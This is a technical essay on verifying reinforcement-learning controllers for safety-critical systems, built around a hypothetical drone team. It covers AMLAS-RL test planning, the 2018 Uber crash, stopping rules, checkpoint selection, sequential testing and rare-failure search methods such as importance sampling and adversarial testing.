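AMLAS-RL, the method that Imrie and colleagues demonstrate on their simulated vehicle, orders the work to give verification some protection. It adapts *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021), which mainly covers programs that learn from a fixed set of labelled examples. In AMLAS, developers prepare separate data for training, internal testing and verification. A reinforcement-learning program generates its own data as it trains, so Imrie and colleagues replace the three data sets with three written plans, completed before training starts.

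1. The *training plan* names the simulator and describes how episodes start and end and what the team will record. The vehicle's episodes ended when it reached the goal, hit the obstacle or had used 500 timesteps. Its energy would last only 250, but the longer limit gave it more chance to explore.
2. The *internal test plan* sets out how the developers will judge their own work. They ran 1,000 missions from random starting positions and compared the averages with the requirements.
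3. An independent team writes the *verification plan*, and the developers don't see it. This team ran the random and near-obstacle missions described earlier. It also used 5,000 missions to estimate the probabilities in a simplified model of the vehicle, which a program could then check against the requirements.

The secrecy matters because developers who know the test can train for it. The vehicle passed the internal test, the random missions and the check of the simplified model. Only the runs that started near the obstacle exposed its weakness. If the developers had known about those runs, they could have added them to the training, and a pass would then have been weaker evidence of how the vehicle handles other difficult situations.

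Imrie and colleagues advise returning to the planning stage after this result, but their example ends before a second attempt. A real project would need time for that attempt. It would also need new tests, because the developers would by then know what the old ones contained. Hawkins and colleagues similarly expect developers to return to earlier stages as a result of verification, and sometimes to the requirements.

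The example also shows how a plan can be too lenient. The vehicle passed the internal test by reaching its goal in 60.2 percent of missions, when 60 percent was required. With 1,000 missions, chance alone could move that figure by about three points either way. A better plan would require the lower end of that range to be at least 60 percent. The printed verification formulas also swap the codes for reaching the goal and hitting the obstacle, so as written they require a collision in at least 60 percent of missions. The reported results are labeled correctly, so this is probably only a printing error, but it is a good reason to have somebody review the verification plan before anyone relies on it.

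AMLAS-RL prescribes an order of work without saying how long each part should take. The drone team would have to add dates:

- The training plan could allow eight runs and forbid changes to the reward or simulator after week 4.
- The internal test plan could require the 300,000 simulated landings without a dangerous failure that the target calls for.
- The verification plan could divide the 1,800 field landings among wind speeds and times of day, and keep some simulated scenarios in reserve for a second version.

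It would also help to write down who may shorten verification and how much doing so would weaken the safety claim. The training plan should include the rule for ending each training run.

### Ways to save time

Running many simulators at once can shorten training. Kaufmann and colleagues simulated 100 drones in parallel, and Tracey and colleagues ran 1,000 copies of the tokamak simulator. The tokamak team needed that many because a one-second discharge took about five hours to simulate. Earlier work on the same tokamak found that adding copies eventually stops helping. More copies also don't reduce the simulator gap, because every copy leaves out the same things.

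Making each simulation faster can reduce its accuracy. Tracey and colleagues made their simulator two to three times faster by relaxing the precision of its calculations, with no significant effect on simulated performance. This suggests that the less precise calculations are adequate, but it can't reveal an error that both versions of the simulator share.

They saved more time by cutting a long task into pieces. Normally, every attempt has to get through the easy beginning before the policy can practise the difficult middle. They let some simulators start partway through the discharge, and training time for one task fell from 40 hours to about 10. However, behaviour learned on separate pieces might not work over the whole discharge. For example, a policy might learn to drive the coil currents too hard if they reset at the start of the next piece. To prevent this, the team kept some simulators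 running the whole discharge, and a test on the real tokamak went as expected. The drone team could practise the last five metres of the descent in the same way, but it would have to check that real approaches reach that point at the speeds and angles used in training.

Training can also start from an existing controller. The tokamak team tested this by moving the plasma's target position downward and continuing to train an old policy. For a shift of 2 cm, this was much faster than starting again. For 10 cm it helped with two seeds out of three, and for 20 cm it seemed to do harm. The new controller can also have the old one's faults.

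Demonstrations from human pilots or a conventional controller can also shorten training, because the program doesn't have to discover every difficult manoeuvre by chance. Tracey and colleagues propose using records of past experiments in this way. The weakness for a safety-critical system is that skilled pilots rarely get into serious trouble, so their flights contain few examples of how to recover from it.

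A team can also keep a classical controller and learn only a correction to it. The command to each motor would be

$$u = u_{\text{classical}} + \delta, \qquad |\delta| \le 0.1$$

where 1 is full power and $\delta$ is the output of the learned policy. The drone can then fly reasonably well before any training, and the policy can never change a command by more than a tenth of full power. This limits what a bad policy can do, but it also limits what a good one can do in a strong gust. The classical controller's safety record does not cover the combination either, because small corrections at the wrong moments can build up into an oscillation.

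Swift combined the two differently. Its policy chose the total thrust and rotation rates, and a conventional controller converted them into motor commands. Kaufmann and colleagues preferred this arrangement because it transfers well from simulation to real drones. Bahnam and colleagues removed the conventional controller because it behaves unpredictably when the motors are near their limits. Keeping it is probably better for a delivery drone, which can stay well away from those limits.

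The last option is to limit the conditions the controller has to handle. Swift flew only one track, and its vision system relied on the surroundings looking as they had in training. The drone company could likewise begin with winds below 8 metres a second and pads in open ground. The controller would have less to learn, and the 1,800 field landings would be spread over fewer conditions. But the company would need a dependable way to keep the drone out of the excluded conditions, including wind that rises after takeoff. It would also need more evidence before relaxing the limits.

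Of these options, only narrowing the conditions directly increases how much a given amount of field evidence can show. The others mainly save training time, which helps safety only if the team uses that time for testing.

### Schedule pressure before the Uber crash

On March 18, 2018, a self-driving Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across the road. The case concerns automated driving in general, not reinforcement learning in particular, but officials investigated it and journalists reported in detail on the company's deadlines.

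The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reports that the car detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact but never correctly identified her as a pedestrian. Its software did not brake hard when a collision was unavoidable, and relied on the operator to step in. The operator was looking down toward her phone, which was streaming a television show. The car's manufacturer, Volvo, had fitted its own emergency braking, but this switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. In simulations, Volvo's system avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations.

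Uber's self-driving group had planned to launch a service in Arizona by December, according to Fortune (2018). Autofile, citing the New York Times, describes "mounting pressure" to meet that goal and to give the chief executive a smooth ride in April. The group was struggling to reach a target of 20 km between human interventions. Business Insider reported that the programme's total test distance rose from one million miles in September 2017 to more than three million by the time of the crash.

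During those months the group weakened two safeguards. In the autumn of 2017 it went from two operators in each car to one. Uber told the NTSB that this allowed it to run more test cars, and that a new tablet had simplified the second operator's work enough for one person to do both jobs. In November, according to Business Insider, a planning document limited a year-end demonstration to one "bad experience" per ride. Two days later, engineers announced by email that they were turning off the car's ability to brake hard or swerve in an emergency.

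The email gave safety as the reason, although the two-day gap is suggestive. The engineers feared that sudden manoeuvres could endanger other drivers, and expected the operator to handle real emergencies. Current and former employees told Business Insider that the wish to impress the chief executive may have contributed, and that bonuses rewarded speed. Uber replied that only a few people had received bonuses for reaching milestones, and that it had ended those bonuses. In its safety report, Uber acknowledged that some of its measures of progress had created "perverse incentives".

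The NTSB gave the operator's distraction as the probable cause. It also blamed the group's poor risk assessment, weak supervision of operators and failure to keep them from becoming inattentive, all of which it traced to an inadequate safety culture. Its statement of probable cause does not mention a deadline. There is good evidence that the group was under schedule pressure while it was removing safeguards, but much weaker evidence that the pressure was the reason. The group had no safety division or formal safety plan, so it might have made the same decisions even with another year.

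Uber stopped testing on public roads the day after the crash and resumed on December 20, 2018, so the suspension took up nearly all the time left before the planned launch. The cars returned with two operators and with Volvo's emergency braking switched on. They were limited to 25 miles an hour on a one-mile loop.

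## When to stop training and which version to keep

The drone team's plan ends each training run after 500,000 simulated landings, whatever the policy has learned. *Stopping Rules for Monte Carlo Methods* (2025) explains that such budgets are common because performance in reinforcement learning can oscillate without settling. Practitioners therefore use fixed budgets, moving-average thresholds, or task-specific cues. A fixed budget is hard to manipulate to get a desired result, but it measures only how much computing the team has used.

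### What the other criteria measure

A team can instead stop when the average return passes a threshold. With the earlier scoring of plus or minus 10 points, a threshold of 9.9 would accept a policy that fails once in 200 landings. A threshold strict enough to meet the target would be too close to 10 to check reliably.

Another option is to stop at a plateau. *Robust optimal well control using an adaptive multi-grid reinforcement learning framework* (2022) treats training as finished when the relative change in return

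$$\frac{|R_i-R_{i-1}|}{R_{i-1}}$$

stays below a chosen tolerance for several updates in a row. If the drone's policy improved from one failure in 1,000 landings to one in 100,000, its return would rise by 0.2 percent in total, spread over many updates. Any practical tolerance would end the training before that.

Some algorithms keep safety separate from the reward. Each unsafe step adds to a *cost*, and training maximises the return while holding the average cost below a limit. *CRAX* (Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for such algorithms, counts a policy as safe if its average cost per episode is below 25. A policy with zero cost in 99 episodes and a cost of 2,000 in the hundredth would therefore count as safe, because its average is only 20. *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (2018) notes that these methods suit frequent costs and were not designed with rare violations in mind.

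Finally, a team can decide when to stop by counting successes. *Quantum reinforcement learning in dynamic environments* (2025) ends training once the program has earned a reward in *k* of its last *n* tries. This count is closer to what a safety engineer wants to know, although a short window can't detect a rare failure.

### When the return is flat but the failure rate isn't

The first section showed by arithmetic that rare failures barely change the return. Experiments show the same for much more common failures. *Positive Safety Margins from Artificial Potential Field Reward Augmentation* (2026) compared 30 training runs that used an extra reward term for keeping clear of obstacles with 30 that did not. At seven of the ten checkpoints, the two groups did not differ significantly in how often they reached the goal safely. Yet by the end, all 30 runs with the extra term had stopped colliding,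 while nine of the 30 without it still collided. Each check covered only 20 goals, so a run with no collisions in a check could still have a collision rate of about 14 percent.

*Automatic Risk Adaptation in Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (2021) compares several methods on a simulated two-legged walker. Their average returns were fairly close, but the best method ended with a failure rate a quarter of one competitor's and a seventh of another's.

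The failure rate can also keep changing after a program has mastered its task. *Trial without Error* (2017) trained a program to play the video game Pong while a safety mechanism blocked certain moves that the researchers had defined as catastrophic. The program still attempted such a move about once in 100 episodes, and its probability of choosing one in a given situation fluctuated between one in a billion and 0.3. The rate of attempts fell only when the researchers set the learning rate, which controls the size of each adjustment to the network, to zero. They concluded that the program kept forgetting what it had learned about catastrophes. Two checkpoints of such a policy could therefore have the same Pong score but very different probabilities of attempting a catastrophic move.

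### Why a later version can be worse

In *Best Policy Tracking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Echevarrieta, Arza and colleagues measured how far policies slip back from their best during training. They trained on seven standard control tasks, with 30 random seeds each, using proximal policy optimization (PPO), a popular algorithm that limits how much each update can change the policy. Their measure is 0 if the latest policy is the best so far, and 1 if it is no better than the average of all the policies up to then. The median ranged from 0.02 on a simple lunar-landing game to 0.44 on a simulated walking robot, where the latest policy had typically lost almost half of the best policy's advantage over the average.

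Longer training can also make performance collapse. Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024), in *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, trained a simulated ant-like robot to walk on an unchanging floor. Over 30 runs, its average performance under PPO rose for about 3 million steps and then collapsed. After 20 million steps, the robot failed every episode, and most of the units in its network had become inactive.

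Researchers call this problem *loss of plasticity*. *AltNet* (2025) defines a network as having lost plasticity if further training can't improve it as effectively as it would improve a freshly initialised one. *No Representation, No Trust* (2024) finds that PPO can't recover from such a collapse, because the network has lost the capacity to learn. The only remedy then is an earlier checkpoint or a reset. Not every task produces a collapse. *Weight Clipping for Deep Continual and Reinforcement Learning* (2024) shows PPO declining gradually in several simulated robot tasks, but omits others where it did not decline.

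The latest explanation concerns the random variation that a policy adds to its actions to explore, which usually shrinks as the policy improves. When this variation is very small, a slight change in the intended action greatly changes the probability of the actions that the program has just tried, so an update of the same size has a much larger effect. *Bridging Exploration and Loss of Plasticity in On-Policy Reinforcement Learning* (Grieco, D'Elia and colleagues, 2026) proves that, under fairly mild conditions, the size of the computed adjustments grows at least as fast as $1/\sigma$, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the variation.

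Grieco and colleagues tested the idea with 100 seeds on a simulated ant whose floor changes friction every 2 million steps. Lowering the learning rate as $\sigma$ shrank prevented the collapse, but the reward stalled slightly above 2,000, while other methods reached about 4,000. A lower learning rate therefore protects a policy but doesn't restore its ability to adapt, whereas keeping $\sigma$ higher did restore it. In another test, they locked one joint of a simulated robot arm, and policies that restarted with a large $\sigma$ relearned the task within 100 updates. Those policies also did better on a real arm. Dohare and colleagues had instead favored continually resetting a few little-used units in the network. When Grieco and colleagues switched off the random variation and compared the final policies, those trained with this method received about 20 percent less reward than the alternatives.

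Plasticity can also disappear early. Bordne and Biedenkapp (2026), in *Towards Understanding the Impact of Plasticity Loss on Reinforcement Learning*, added sensor noise to three simulated tasks and found that plasticity fell most sharply near the start of training. In one of the hardest settings, a four-legged runner with heavy noise, the algorithm's estimates of future reward grew out of control and training never recovered. Of the remedies they tried against sensor noise, resetting the networks every 200,000 steps worked best.

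A policy can also get better in simulation by adapting to the simulator's mistakes. Suppose the drone's simulator exaggerates the cushion of air that forms under a drone near the ground. With enough training, the policy will learn to descend faster and let the cushion slow it down. It will then hit the real ground harder, even though its simulated landings have improved. *Learning to Fold* (2026) describes how a prizewinner in a robot folding contest deliberately moved to the real robot from an earlier checkpoint, because the latest ones had adapted most to quirks in the simulated images. That is one competitor's judgement, but *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) supports it. In that study, a little training in the simulator made simulated results a better guide to real ones, but the improvement did not continue with a lot of training.

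### How much depends on the seed

*GzDRL* (2026) measured how the random seed affects a policy trained to hover, a task close to the drone's. Five runs with the same seed produced identical checkpoints, while five with different seeds varied by 7 percent in final return. In *Reward Observability and the Limits of Offline Checkpoint Selection* (2026), five of eight runs with identical code collapsed, even as the error on held-out data kept falling. One seed collapsed on one model of graphics card but trained normally on another. In *Uncertainty-Gated Exploration Noise Suppresses Task Collapse in Online RL Fine-Tuning* (2026), further training of an already capable robot policy left two of three seeds performing far worse than when they started.

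Training statistics do not reliably identify the good seeds. *Functional Graphs for Predicting and Explaining Goal Failure in Sparse Goal-Conditioned RL* (2026) lists one run whose success rate fell from 68 percent at the end of training to 53 percent in evaluation, and another whose rate rose from 53 to 67 percent.

Tomilin and colleagues measured how many seeds a comparison needs by training each of their algorithms 20 times on eight tasks. With two seeds, the 95 percent confidence interval extended about 90 percent either side of the average score. This fell to 40 percent with three seeds and 22 percent with five, and further seeds helped little. Three seeds could also be misleading, because on two tasks the first few runs happened to agree.

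*What Broke & Why* (2026) turns the same concern into a formula, using data from language models. At the usual levels of confidence, the number of seeds needed for each of two settings is roughly

$$n\approx 16\left(\frac{\sigma}{\Delta}\right)^2$$

where $\sigma$ is now the standard deviation between seeds and $\Delta$ is the difference to detect. A gain of five percentage points needed 16 seeds per setting, and a gain of two points needed about 100. If the drone's runs vary by 7 percent, as the hovering runs did, two runs per setting can reveal only a difference of about 20 percent. The team's five exploratory runs can therefore rule out a bad reward but can't choose between two good ones.

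Choosing a controller to release is easier because the team will release only one policy and does not have to know how a setting performs on average over all seeds. A bad seed wastes 2.5 days of computing. The team can benefit from a lucky seed if the resulting policy still does well in a test that was not used to choose it.

### Kuang and Leung's rules

In *Leveraging Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Effective Policy Adoption and Validation*, Kuang and Leung (2019) analyse two rules for deciding when a policy is ready, using aviation safety as their example. Rule I stops after $m$ successes in a row, and Rule II after $m$ successes in total. They recommend Rule I for mission-critical systems, and add mirror-image rules for withdrawing a policy already in service.

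Suppose each trial succeeds with probability $p$ and fails with probability $q=1-p$, independently of the others. Under Rule II, a success takes $1/p$ trials on average, so $m$ successes take $m/p$. This requirement is very weak, since a policy that fails half the time reaches 3,000 successes after about 6,000 trials.

For Rule I, let $E_m$ be the average number of trials needed for $m$ successes in a row. Kuang and Leung use generating functions, but there is a shorter route:

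1. To get $m$ in a row, the policy must first get $m-1$ in a row, which takes $E_{m-1}$ trials on average.
2. It then makes one more trial. With probability $p$ this succeeds and the test is over. With probability $q$ it fails, and the count starts again from zero, which takes another $E_m$ trials on average.
3. So $E_m=E_{m-1}+1+qE_m$, which rearranges to $E_m=(E_{m-1}+1)/p$.
4. Starting from $E_0=0$, this gives $E_1=1/p$, then $E_2=1/p+1/p^2$, and so on. Adding up the series gives

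$$E_m=\frac{1}{p}+\frac{1}{p^2}+\dots+\frac{1}{p^m}=\frac{1-p^m}{q\,p^m}$$

The flaw is that this number is finite for any policy that ever succeeds, so even a poor policy eventually passes if the testers keep going. With $m=3{,}000$, a pass should show a failure rate below 0.1 percent by the 3/*n* bound. A policy that fails exactly 0.1 percent of the time has only a 5 percent chance of completing its first 3,000 trials without a failure. But under Rule I it passes after about 19,000 trials on average, which take less than two and a half hours in the drone's simulator. A policy that fails twice as often passes after about 202,000 trials on average, or one day.

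The first of these policies would fail about 19 times before passing. Counting all the trials would give a correct estimate of its failure rate, but Rule I uses only the last 3,000. Kuang and Leung suggest adopting a policy only if the average number of trials is small enough relative to $m$, but that average depends on $p$, which the testers are trying to find out. It is simpler to limit the actual number of trials in advance, and a limit of 3,000 makes the rule an ordinary fixed test.

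Rule I also assumes that every trial tests the same policy. During training the policy changes with every update, so 3,000 successes in a row may come from dozens of versions, and the team can release only one of them.

The opposite mistake is to give up too soon. In *Performance Dynamics and Termination Errors in Reinforcement Learning* (2019), Kuang and Leung consider a learner who quits as soon as bad results equal or outnumber good ones. If the full series would contain $k$ good results for every bad one, in random order, the chance of quitting wrongly is $2/(k+1)$, or 20 percent when nine results in ten are good. In real training the bad results come mostly at the start, so the chance is probably higher, and the drone team should not abandon a run because of poor results on the first day.

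### Choosing among checkpoints

A training run can leave dozens of saved checkpoints, and which one is kept often depends on a software default. Echevarrieta and colleagues found that one popular library, Stable Baselines3, returns the last policy unless the user specifies otherwise. Two others, Sample Factory and RL Games, return the policy with the best recent training scores. A third option is to pause training regularly and test the current policy on separate validation episodes.

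Validation worked best in the experiments of Echevarrieta and colleagues, and added about 20 percent to the resources used in training. Excluding ties, it picked a better policy than the last one in 66 percent of cases where performance had dropped slightly, 95 percent where it had dropped moderately, and 100 percent where it had dropped badly. Training scores were much less useful, partly because they come from the same data that produced the updates. *A Change of Frame Makes the Capture Point Proprioceptive* (2026) reports a similar result for a humanoid robot balancing on one leg. The training reward levelled off while the success rate varied widely between neighbouring checkpoints, and the best checkpoint was neither the last nor the one with the highest reward.

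These comparisons concern average performance, and Echevarrieta and colleagues used only five episodes for each check. Choosing by failures is harder. Suppose a team has 20 checkpoints, each with a true failure rate of 1 percent, and tests each one on 200 episodes. The chance that a given checkpoint shows no failures is

$$0.99^{200}\approx 0.134$$

If the results are independent, the chance that at least one of the 20 shows no failures is

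$$1-(1-0.134)^{20}\approx 0.94$$

So although all 20 checkpoints are equally bad, the team will almost certainly find at least one with a perfect record, and on average two or three. The one it picks will still fail at the usual 1 percent rate in the next test, and the team may wrongly conclude that the new test is harder.

The usual confidence bound also fails when it is applied to many checkpoints. For one checkpoint, 200 episodes without a failure support a claim that the failure rate is below 1.5 percent, with a 5 percent risk of error. If 20 checkpoints each have a true failure rate of 1.5 percent, there is about a 63 percent chance that at least one completes 200 episodes without a failure and is wrongly judged to be below that rate.

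Choosing a checkpoint by its test results matters less when the score is an average over a large test. In *JaxNaviSim* (2026), a ship-navigation benchmark, choosing among the last ten checkpoints by their results on the test days raised the score by 0.13 percentage points on average and 0.32 at most. When failures are rare and tests are short, most of the difference between checkpoints is luck, so choosing the one with the best result mostly selects for luck.

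The problem is worse on real hardware because each test is expensive. *Post-Convergence Sim-to-Real Policy Transfer* (2025) describes the usual practice as trial and error, in which engineers try several high-scoring policies on the robot and keep one that works. *RACE* (2026) ranks checkpoints without running them on the robot, by comparing their predictions with recordings of successful runs. This could save time, but recordings of successes probably contain little information about rare failures.

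### Keeping the final test honest

The simplest remedy is to test the chosen checkpoint again on episodes that played no part in the choice. Fox, Lee and colleagues (2020) did this for insulin controllers in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Closed-Loop Blood Glucose Control*. Using simulated diabetes patients, they chose models on validation data and measured them on extensive test data. They warn that the common practice of reporting the final model after a handful of runs is dangerous. *WireCraft* (2026), a benchmark for robots that handle cables, had no separate test set and labels its results as optimistic.

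Another remedy is to hold each checkpoint to a stricter standard. To keep the total risk of a false claim at 5 percent across 20 checkpoints, the team can allow each one a risk of 0.25 percent. The bound then rises from about 3/*n* to about 6/*n*, so each checkpoint needs twice as many clean episodes. Testing all 20 checkpoints against the drone's target would take 600,000 landings each, or 60 days of simulation in total. A fresh test of one chosen checkpoint takes 300,000 landings, or a day and a half.

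Testing one checkpoint repeatedly has the same effect as testing many checkpoints. A controller with twice the target failure rate has a 0.25 percent chance of completing its first 300,000 landings without a dangerous failure. If the team runs the simulator for a week and accepts any 300,000 consecutive landings without a dangerous failure, the chance is about 6 percent.

A *sequential test* allows continuous checking because its stopping points take the repeated looks into account. The classic version, which the statistician Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s, compares two possible failure rates. For the drone, these could be the target, $p_0=0.00001$, and a rate ten times better, $p_1=0.000001$. After $n$ landings with $k$ dangerous failures, the evidence for the better rate is approximately

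$$L=n(p_0-p_1)-k\ln\frac{p_0}{p_1}$$

The team accepts the controller if $L$ reaches 2.94 and rejects it if $L$ falls to −2.94. These limits, $\pm\ln(0.95/0.05)$, give about a 5 percent risk of accepting a controller whose failure rate is $p_0$, and at most about a 5 percent risk of rejecting one whose failure rate is $p_1$.

The controller passes after 327,000 landings with no dangerous failure, 583,000 with one, or 839,000 with two. It fails immediately if two dangerous failures happen within the first 184,000 landings. The ordinary test of 300,000 clean landings would reject about a quarter of controllers that are ten times better than the target. The sequential test rejects about one in 20 of these controllers and takes about two days on average. The team must set the two rates and the limits before the first landing, because adjusting them later would bring back the original problem.

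### The last two weeks before the freeze

The drone team freezes its controller at the end of week 6. During week 5 it completes the three final training runs, which differ only in their seeds, and does not change the reward or simulator. It saves a checkpoint every 25,000 landings, which gives 20 per run. It also flies an early and a late checkpoint from the first finished run for 150 field landings each, alternating between them so that both fly in the same weather.

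At the end of the week, the team has to decide whether another run is worthwhile. These signs can help:

| What the team checks | More training may help | More training probably won't help |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous failures at the last few checkpoints | Falling steadily in all three runs | Jumping up and down between neighbours |
| Field landings | Late checkpoint is more accurate, as in simulation | Late checkpoint is less accurate, despite better simulated results |
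| Random variation in the actions | Still substantial | Almost gone, and the return is slipping |
| Estimates of future reward | Close to what landings really earn | Above 10, which no landing can earn |
| Ability to learn a small invented task | Similar to a new network's | Much worse than a new network's |
| Causes of the remaining failures | Conditions the simulator can produce more often | Conditions the simulator leaves out |

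The invented task adapts a probe that Bordne and Biedenkapp used. They added random offsets to a network's outputs and measured how much of the resulting error the network could remove in a fixed number of steps. The team should run the probe on a copy of the policy so that the original doesn't change.

Even if the signs are good, one more run uses 500,000 of the 1.4 million simulated landings available in week 6. After the selection described below, about 480,000 would remain. That is enough for the final test if nothing goes wrong, but one dangerous failure would extend the test beyond the deadline. Unless the failures are falling quickly, the team should stop training and use week 6 as follows:

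1. Run all 60 checkpoints through the same 2,000 simulated landings and keep the six with the fewest dangerous failures. This takes 120,000 landings and removes the clearly bad ones.
2. Run those six through 50,000 new landings each, or 300,000 in all. Choose the one with the fewest dangerous failures. If several tie, prefer one whose neighbours from the same run also did well, since its result is less likely to be luck.
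3. Record the choice and freeze the file. Slightly more than two days of the week have passed.
4. Start the sequential test on scenarios that nobody has used for training or selection. There are 980,000 landings left, enough to pass with up to two dangerous failures. A controller that hasn't passed when they run out has failed.
5. Use the remaining field landings, about 210, on the frozen controller. They can reveal a gross fault or a simulator error, but even a perfect record would only show a failure rate below about 1.4 percent.

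If the controller fails the test, the team can't simply give the runner-up the same test, because two tests that each have a 5 percent risk of passing an inadequate controller have a combined risk of nearly 10 percent. The team could have planned for two candidates by allowing each a risk of 2.5 percent, which raises the number of landings required without a failure from 327,000 to about 404,000. Otherwise it has to delay the freeze, restrict the conditions in which the drone flies, or make a weaker claim based on all the failures it counted.

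## Searching for rare failures before release

By the time independent verification begins in week 7, the drone controller has passed its simulated test, so more random landings will rarely produce a failure. At the target failure rate, a full day of simulation produces only two failures. In their NASA Ames Research Center slides, *Adversarial RL-Informed Sampling*, Lipkis and Agogino (2023) call random testing inefficient and inaccurate when failures are rare.

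The estimate is inaccurate because it rests on few failures. If the failure probability is $p$, then $n$ landings contain $np$ failures on average, and the actual count typically differs from that by about $\sqrt{np}$. The relative error is therefore about $1/\sqrt{np}$. *SCARCE* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) calculates that measuring a probability of one in 100,000 to within 10 percent takes about ten million runs. The drone's simulator would need 50 days to complete that many, but the verifiers have only 42 days.

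*"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles* (2022) argues that rarity is the root of the safety problem for self-driving cars, because dangerous events seldom occur and the situations that might cause them are extremely varied. Instead of testing at random, a team can search for failures deliberately. Stanford AI Lab's *black box safety validation* separates three aims for such a search: finding any failure, finding the most likely failure, and estimating the probability of failure. The distinction matters because a team could find ten crashes without learning whether the controller meets its safety target.

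### Importance sampling

Importance sampling estimates a failure rate. The testers make dangerous conditions more common in the tests than they are in service, then give each failure a smaller weight to compensate. *Surrogate-Guided Adaptive Importance Sampling for Failure Probability Estimation* (2026) gives the usual weight:

$$w=\frac{\text{probability of the conditions in service}}{\text{probability of the conditions in the tests}}$$

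The estimated failure rate is the sum of the weights of all the failures, divided by the number of tests.

Suppose strong gusts affect one drone landing in 1,000, and the controller fails in 1 percent of those landings and in no others. Its failure rate is then one in 100,000 landings. The testers run 10,000 landings and put a strong gust in half of them.

| Conditions | Share in service | Share in tests | Weight | Tests | Failures expected |
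|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong gust | 0.1% | 50% | 0.002 | 5,000 | 50 |
| No strong gust | 99.9% | 50% | 1.998 | 5,000 | 0 |

The estimated failure rate is $50\times0.002/10{,}000=0.00001$, which is correct, and the simulation takes only 72 minutes. Random testing would take five million landings, or 25 days, to collect 50 failures.

The method works this well only because the testers already knew that gusts were the problem. Suppose the controller also fails once in 50,000 landings without a strong gust, perhaps because of low sun in the camera. The true rate is then three times the target. There is a 90 percent chance that this failure appears in none of the 5,000 calm tests, which leaves the estimate at about one in 100,000. If it appears once, its weight of 1.998 raises the estimate to about 21 times the target. The estimate is right on average over many repetitions, but a team that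 runs the test once will probably be badly misled.

*Safe cross-entropy-based importance sampling for rare event simulations* (2025) notes the same instability when failures occur in several separate regions. Testers can guard against it by drawing a fixed share of the tests from ordinary conditions, as *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) does. If that share is half, no weight can exceed 2, and the testers can calculate a high-confidence limit on the failure rate. They still need enough ordinary tests to notice a failure that nobody anticipated.

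The testers can also use a statistical model that needs little computation to choose where to test. In *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems* (2023), Moss, Kochenderfer and colleagues from Stanford and the aviation company Xwing refit such a model after each round of simulations and use it for all three of the aims above. They intend the method for certification work where each simulation needs a lot of computation.

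### Splitting a failure into stages

Another way to estimate a rate is to treat the failure as the last of several less unlikely events. For the drone, the testers could measure how close each touchdown comes to the edge of the pad. Perhaps one landing in ten comes within 80 cm, one in ten of those comes within 50 cm, and so on through five stages, the last of which is a touchdown outside the pad. The failure probability is the product:

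$$0.1\times0.1\times0.1\times0.1\times0.1=0.00001$$

The testers start with 20,000 random landings and keep the 2,000 that came closest to the edge. They slightly alter the gusts in those landings, run them again, and keep an altered landing only if it is still within 80 cm of the edge. They repeat this until they have 20,000 landings for the second stage, then again keep the closest tenth. Wang and colleagues estimate that such a failure takes about 100,000 runs to find this way, compared with ten million by random testing. The 100,000 runs take half a day in the drone's simulator.

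The distances have to suit the controller. *Directional subset simulation method for reliability analysis* (2026) explains that a stage that is too hard to reach becomes a rare-event problem itself, and that more stages are needed if each is too easy. In practice, testers choose each distance after seeing the previous stage's results.

Staging requires a score that measures how close a successful run came to failing, and a poor score can hide a whole class of failures. For example, a score based on distance from the edge of the pad would give no warning of a motor that cuts out above the middle. If most of the close landings in the first stage involve side winds, the later stages may contain only landings in side winds. *Efficient rare event estimation for multimodal and high-dimensional system reliability* (2025) combines staging with importance sampling for systems that fail in several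 ways. Wang and colleagues instead learn the score from labelled examples of success and failure, but a good controller provides few failures to learn from.

### Adversarial search

In an adversarial search, a program controls the drone's surroundings and tries to make it crash. *Safety and Reliability of DRL Agents Through Testing and Safety Monitoring* (Zolfagharian, 2024) runs this kind of search with an evolutionary algorithm, which repeatedly selects the most promising test episodes, recombines them and alters them. It aims to find as many unsafe episodes as possible within a limited number of simulations. Zolfagharian distinguishes unsafe episodes from those in which the controller earns too little reward, since a car that runs a red light may arrive early and score well.

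This kind of search doesn't measure how often a controller fails. If 40 of 1,000 attempts end in a crash, that doesn't mean the controller fails 4 percent of the time, because the program chose those attempts for being dangerous. Finding no failures is weak evidence of safety, since the search may have been poor.

The crashes can be unrealistic too. A program that can choose any wind will soon crash the drone with a hurricane. One remedy is to look for the most likely failure. Lipkis and Agogino model a run as a series of random disturbances and multiply the probabilities at each step to get the probability of the whole run. For example, three independent gusts with a probability of one in 50 each have a combined probability of one in 125,000. They are therefore a more likely cause of a crash than a single gust with a probability of one in a million, and a more urgent problem.

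*Evaluation as Evolution* (2026) applies a similar restraint to simulated traffic. Its search changes the paths of other road users and penalises departures from their normal behaviour. The paper criticises earlier searches for relying on a few hand-picked variables, such as starting positions, and for coping poorly with many interacting vehicles.

Testers can also use an adversary to estimate a failure rate if they record how far it departed from normal behaviour and correct for this with importance-sampling weights. In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (2023), Feng, Sun and colleagues trained the cars around the test vehicle to create danger at selected moments. According to Mcity, the University of Michigan's centre for vehicle testing, the researchers removed the long uneventful stretches from the training data so that the networks learned only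 from moments that affected safety. Testing was between 1,000 and 100,000 times faster than with ordinary simulated traffic, and still gave an unbiased estimate of the crash rate. That estimate depends on an accurate model of normal traffic, because the weights are calculated from that model.

### Learning from weaker versions

A well-trained controller fails too rarely for its failures to guide a search, but its earlier checkpoints failed often. In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, researchers at DeepMind used those earlier failures to train a predictor, a network that estimates the chance of failure from a given starting situation. Training had already produced this data, so they didn't need to run extra simulations to collect it.

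To find a failure, their program draws many ordinary starting situations, runs only the one that the predictor rates as most dangerous, and repeats. To estimate a rate, it uses importance sampling. If $p(x)$ is the probability of situation $x$ in service, $q(x)$ its probability in the tests and $f(x)$ the chance of failure there, the error of the estimate depends on

$$\sum_x \frac{p(x)^2 f(x)}{q(x)}$$

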